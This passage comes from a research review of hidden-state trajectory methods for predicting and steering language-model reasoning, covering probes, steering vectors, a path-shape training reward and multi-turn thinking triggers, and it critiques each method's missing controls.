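They also tested whether a probe could locate the step where an attempt goes wrong. They had the model continue failed traces many times from successive points, and looked for the first step after which continuations almost never reached the correct answer, whether they started from that step or a later one. These steps usually come late in the trace. At both model sizes, no single probe located them better than a rule that predicts a late step from the trace's length. At 4B, a probe trained for this task did worse than the rule or tied with it in all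 ten runs.

The scores also depend on how researchers train the probe. For the 8B model, the network trained on final answers gave higher scores to traces that had passed a point of no return than to failed traces that were still recoverable (AUROC 0.76). A second network, which was trained on success rates from the continuations and differed in several other ways, scored the same states in the opposite order (AUROC 0.40). A high score from either network is therefore hard to interpret as a general measure of how well the reasoning is going.

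### A checklist for new claims

1. **Separate the questions.** All attempts at a question belong on the same side of the split between training and testing. Otherwise a predictor can memorise which questions the model fails.
2. **Compare attempts at the same question.** If there is only one attempt per question, report how well the question alone predicts the outcome.
3. **Test length.** Give the AUROC of token count on the same traces, then repeat the main test among traces of similar length.
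4. **Test the final state alone.** Use the same kind of classifier with the same number of components. A claim about the path's shape needs an improvement over this baseline.
5. **Stop before the answer.** Cut each trace before it first states its final answer, which may come well before the answer marker.
6. **Try an unseen domain and format.** Apply the predictor unchanged, then retrain it there. If only the retrained version works, the signal exists but is specific to the material.

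None of the three main studies of correctness in this area meets every condition.

| Check | Sun and colleagues | *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same-question comparison | No | No | Yes |
| Length baseline | Step count only | No | No |
| Final-state baseline | Yes, about equal to the path | No | No, but the ranking uses only the end state |
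| Unseen domain | Yes, much weaker | No | Yes, mixed results |

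## Intervening on a path to correct or shorten reasoning

If the shape of a path helps produce right or wrong answers, changing the path should change the answers. Several studies have tried this or something close to it, and most report higher accuracy. Few include the controls needed to show whether the change in the path caused the improvement.

### Pulling a path back towards correct solutions

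Sun and colleagues designed an intervention that depends on how far a path is from a reference path, rather than adding one fixed vector everywhere. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

1. Take correct solutions to the training questions. At the token before each "Step" marker, record the final-layer state and reduce it to 128 principal components.
2. For each step number $j$, average these states to get $\mu_j$. The averages in order form the reference path.
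3. On separate data, choose a tolerance for each step that catches incorrect solutions while leaving most correct ones alone.
4. While the model solves a new question, measure the deviation $\delta_j = \|z_j - \mu_j\|$ at each step and keep a running total.
5. If the deviation or the total exceeds its tolerance, move the state towards $\mu_j$, using only the top 32 components.

Suppose the average state of correct solutions at step 3 is (4, 2), and the method tolerates a distance of up to 2 from it. A new solution reaches (7, 6), which is 5 away, so the method intervenes. Moving the state halfway back gives (5.5, 4), or (5.5, 6) if the method can change only the first coordinate. The method also uses a running total of the deviations to detect slower drift. Deviations of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9 are each within the tolerance, but their total of 5.2 may exceed the limit set for the total.

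Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on questions that the model had originally answered in six steps, and from 67.69% to 75.38% on those it had answered in seven. It hardly changed on questions with five steps or fewer. The percentages fit gains of 13 correct answers on 171 six-step questions (from 129 to 142) and five on 65 seven-step questions (from 44 to 49). If nothing changed on the other questions, these 18 extra correct answers would raise accuracy on the full test set of 1,319 questions by 1.4 percentage points.

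The method preserved at least 97% of the answers that were already correct, so in the six-step group it broke at most three and repaired between 13 and 16 of the 42 wrong answers. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a repair or a loss, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The seven-step result is weaker, since a split as lopsided as its five repairs and no losses would occur about 6% of the time.

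This doesn't show that the reference path matters. Some solutions may take six steps because the model made a mistake, and almost any disturbance might improve them. A test with random pushes of the same size at the same steps would settle this, but Sun and colleagues don't report one. The reference path is also an average over many different questions, so a large deviation from it may only mean that the question is unusual.

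The choice of layer is puzzling too. Sun and colleagues computed the reference path at the final layer and name no other layer for the push. A final-layer state affects only the probabilities of the next token, because later tokens draw on states from earlier layers. Because the model always chose its most probable token, a push just before "Step" could matter only if it made the model write something else. But moving a state towards the average pre-"Step" state should usually make "Step" more likely. Either the push changed a few step boundaries, or the researchers applied it in a way they don't describe.

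*AutoCRAT* (2026) argues that any change to a hidden state ultimately acts through the next-token probabilities. But a change at a middle layer can also affect later tokens through attention, even if the next token stays the same. To separate the two routes, researchers could take corrected solutions, cut each one just after the first changed token, and have the unmodified model finish it. If the model is as accurate as it was with the intervention, the changed token was enough to produce the improvement.

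Other researchers look for a single direction associated with correctness instead of a reference path. *ChainSearch* (2026) compares three kinds of steering vector: one from a probe that predicts correctness, one from the difference between average correct and incorrect states, and one optimised directly to produce the right output. If only the optimised vector worked, we would learn little about ordinary reasoning, because optimisation can find a vector the model never uses on its own.

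### Acting only when failure is predicted

Sun and colleagues also intervened when the model was about to write its answer marker. They either inserted text, such as "Wait, let me double check.", or used a method they call Prolong, which pushes the hidden states away from the region associated with ending. They applied each intervention first to every question, and then only to the 12.3% of questions for which their late-step predictor forecast a wrong answer.

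The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is the expected change from intervening on a random 12.3% of questions, which is 12.3% of the first value.

| Intervention | Every question | Flagged questions only | Random 12.3% (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 | −0.20 |
| Insert "Let me double-check..." | −11.70 | +0.23 | −1.44 |
| Insert "Wait..." | −30.50 | −0.68 | −3.75 |
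| Insert "Hmm..." | −36.00 | −0.61 | −4.43 |
| Prolong, last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 | +0.06 |
| Prolong, middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 | +0.05 |

The predictor does better than random selection in every row, so it picks useful moments. But its large improvements over constant intervention, up to 35 points, come mostly from not intervening when the answer was already correct. Inserting "Wait" or "Hmm" lowered accuracy slightly even when the predictor chose the questions.

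The predictor flagged about 162 questions, of which 90 had wrong answers and about 72 had correct ones. Inserting "Step" repaired 26 of the wrong answers (29%) and broke 14 of the correct ones (about 19%), for a net gain of 12 correct answers.

A trigger can be useful even if it doesn't cause the errors it predicts. Any signal that picks out likely failures will help, because intervening on an answer that is already wrong can't lose a correct one. Researchers could test the value of the path by comparing this predictor with other triggers that flag the same number of questions, such as solution length or low confidence in the answer. If the path did clearly better, it would be a better warning sign, but this wouldn't show that its late steps made the answer wrong.

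### Making solutions longer or shorter

The vector behind Prolong is the average difference between the state before the answer marker and the states before each step of the same solution:

$$s = \text{average over } k \text{ of } \left(h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{step } k}\right).$$

Sun and colleagues add $\alpha s$ to the hidden state. A positive $\alpha$ should bring the answer sooner and a negative one should delay it. Solution length changed fairly steadily up to a strength of about 0.8 in either direction, and accuracy moved by only about a point up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the model fell into loops, repeating the same step content, so the extra length contained no further reasoning. Loops were rare (under 1%) at strengths of 0.5 or less.

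The method description places the intervention at the token just before the answer marker. An intervention there can't shorten a solution that is already complete, so the length experiments must also have intervened earlier. The paper's overhead estimate includes an intervention at every token.

Sun and colleagues also applied the middle-layer Prolong vector from GSM8K to MATH-500 without adjusting it. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems out of 500. They call this causal evidence that the geometry reflects general properties of mathematical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the model less likely to write the answer marker and more likely to write "Step", which would work on any problem with the same layout.

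To test this, researchers could directly raise or lower the answer marker's score until the average reasoning length matches that under steering. If accuracy is also the same at each length, steering offers no benefit beyond controlling when the reasoning stops. Researchers could also add a random vector of equal size to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

### Path shape as a training reward

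*Beyond Scalars* uses path shape during training, so the finished model needs no intervention while it writes. The method is GRPO, the reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1, which compares responses to the same question, here in groups of eight. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.1\,\bigl(\text{Norm}(M) - \text{Norm}(K)\bigr),$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ rewards a correct answer and the right format, $M$ is TRACED's net displacement per token, $K$ is its average curvature, and Norm puts the two on a common scale.

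| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 30.93% | 24.60% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GRPO | 39.65% | 28.33% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GRPO with path score | 43.97% | 30.65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 62.25% | 44.00% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 67.83% | 47.20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO with path score | 71.22% | 50.10% |

The path score improved on ordinary GRPO by 2.3 to 4.3 points. *Beyond Scalars* attributes this partly to hard questions on which all eight responses fail. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group because every response gets the same reward, but the path score gives them different scores.

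The path score has more influence in these groups than its weight of 0.1 suggests. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two wrong responses have path scores of 0.2 and −0.2, their rewards differ by only 0.04, but the division turns them into +1 and −1, as if one response had been right and the other wrong. The weight cancels out, and the model trains on path shape alone. The same happens when every response is correct.

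Any score that varies would break ties, including one that favours short responses. $M$ favours them because dividing by the number of tokens usually overcorrects for length. The gains could therefore come from training the model to write less, which might, for instance, leave fewer responses that run on without reaching an answer. *Beyond Scalars* doesn't report how long the responses were after training.

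The deciding control is a third kind of training run that replaces the path score with a reward for brevity and produces responses of the same length. A run with random tie-breaking scores would also help. Each kind of run needs to be repeated several times, because two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can differ by a few points.

### Triggering extra thinking in a conversation

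In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied hidden-state paths across the turns of a conversation. They recorded one middle-layer state per turn, at the last token of the user's message. Their tasks were mathematics and programming problems with instructions spread over several turns, and τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the model looks up and changes airline bookings or retail orders.

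Their "curvature" is the cosine of the angle between successive moves:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t-1}\|}, \qquad v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}.$$

The first measure is 1 if the path continues straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses. A sharp turn therefore gives a low value here, but a high value with Menger curvature or TRACED's formula. The second measure, variance slope, is positive if the states spread out as the conversation goes on.

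Successful conversations had a higher average $\kappa$ in all six pairings of task and model, so their paths reversed less. The difference was 0.148 for programming and between 0.030 and 0.088 for the other pairings. Near a right angle, a difference of 0.030 corresponds to less than two degrees. Variance slope was also higher in successful conversations, though the difference wasn't significant for the airline tasks.

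Failed conversations are longer, and Liang, Yu and colleagues say that taking one state per turn removes this confound. Doing so equalises the number of tokens between points but not the number of turns. If the states spread out at first and then settle, a longer conversation will have a lower variance slope whether or not it fails. The path may also partly reflect which actions the model took, since all three actions were replies in 23.6% of three-action windows in failed airline conversations, compared with 9.1% in successful ones.

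They then used the measures to decide when Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B should write a reasoning trace before acting. The models always wrote one on the first two turns, when curvature isn't yet defined. After that, they wrote one only when $\kappa$ fell below a threshold or, in another version, when variance slope rose above one. The headline result is a rise in τ-Bench success from 24.1% to 39.6% with 11.2% fewer tokens, though it should be read alongside the averages over the two models and two domains.

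| When the model writes a trace | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | 34.9% |
| Every turn | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then by variance slope | 38.1% |
| First two turns, then by curvature | 39.4% |
| Better of the two signals in each setting | 39.6% |

Of the 15.5-point gain, 10.7 points come from reasoning on the first two turns, before the path is used. The path signals add up to 4.7 points. This may overstate their contribution, because the curvature threshold differs between settings and the result is sensitive to it. For the smaller model on retail tasks, thresholds of −0.15, −0.20 and −0.25 gave 38.8%, 39.7% and 36.3%.

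The variance-slope trigger is odd because it fires when the slope is high, which is typical of successful conversations. It still did better than reasoning on only the first two turns, so its benefit can't come only from catching imminent failure. For the smaller model on retail tasks, a trigger that predicted when the model was about to look something up reached 39.3%, almost the same as curvature, without using any path measure.

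The missing control is a trigger that fires as often as the path-based one, but at random turns after the second. If random timing worked as well, the benefit would come from reasoning on only some turns, and using the path to choose them would add nothing.

### Changing the task and measuring the path

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* changes how much reasoning a model has to do, rather than intervening on its path, and checks whether StALT changes too. StALT is roughly the path's speed at its most active layer. The experiments use Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

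StALT was higher in the reasoning model with thinking mode off than in the base model, and higher still with thinking on. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, StALT was highest with thinking off. Switching thinking on brought it back to the base model's level, even though accuracy rose substantially and the output nearly tripled in length. The study suggests that recalling facts dilutes the average. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and it means that StALT alone cannot show whether a model is reasoning more.

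In a second experiment, the prompt included half of a DeepSeek-R1 solution, the full solution, or the full solution plus the answer. Accuracy rose and the output got much shorter. Average StALT fell with half a solution but returned almost to its original level with a full solution. The study still concludes that supplied reasoning replaces internal computation, because StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses, taken separately.

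The average StALT for correct responses and the average for incorrect ones can both fall without StALT changing on any question. Suppose four questions have StALT values of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the model at first solves only the first two. The averages are 9 for correct responses and 5 for incorrect ones. If the supplied solution helps the model solve the third question too, the averages fall to 8 and 4, although no value has changed. Comparing each question's StALT with and without the supplied solution would avoid this problem.

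Fine-tuning the model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems also lowered StALT, while accuracy on those problems improved slightly. On GPQA Diamond, both StALT and accuracy fell. The researchers interpret this as a shift from reasoning to memorised patterns. But fine-tuning also changes the wording, which affects the path's speed between tokens. To control for this, one could run the same traces through the model before and after fine-tuning, so that any change in StALT would have to come from the weights.

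These manipulations change the path only indirectly, through the prompt, the mode or the weights. The answers change too, so higher speed could be a by-product of reasoning. The study acknowledges that its interventions don't isolate a single causal mechanism. A direct test would keep the task the same and shrink each move between tokens at the active layer by, say, a tenth. If accuracy fell more than it does after random changes of the same size, the speed itself would affect accuracy.
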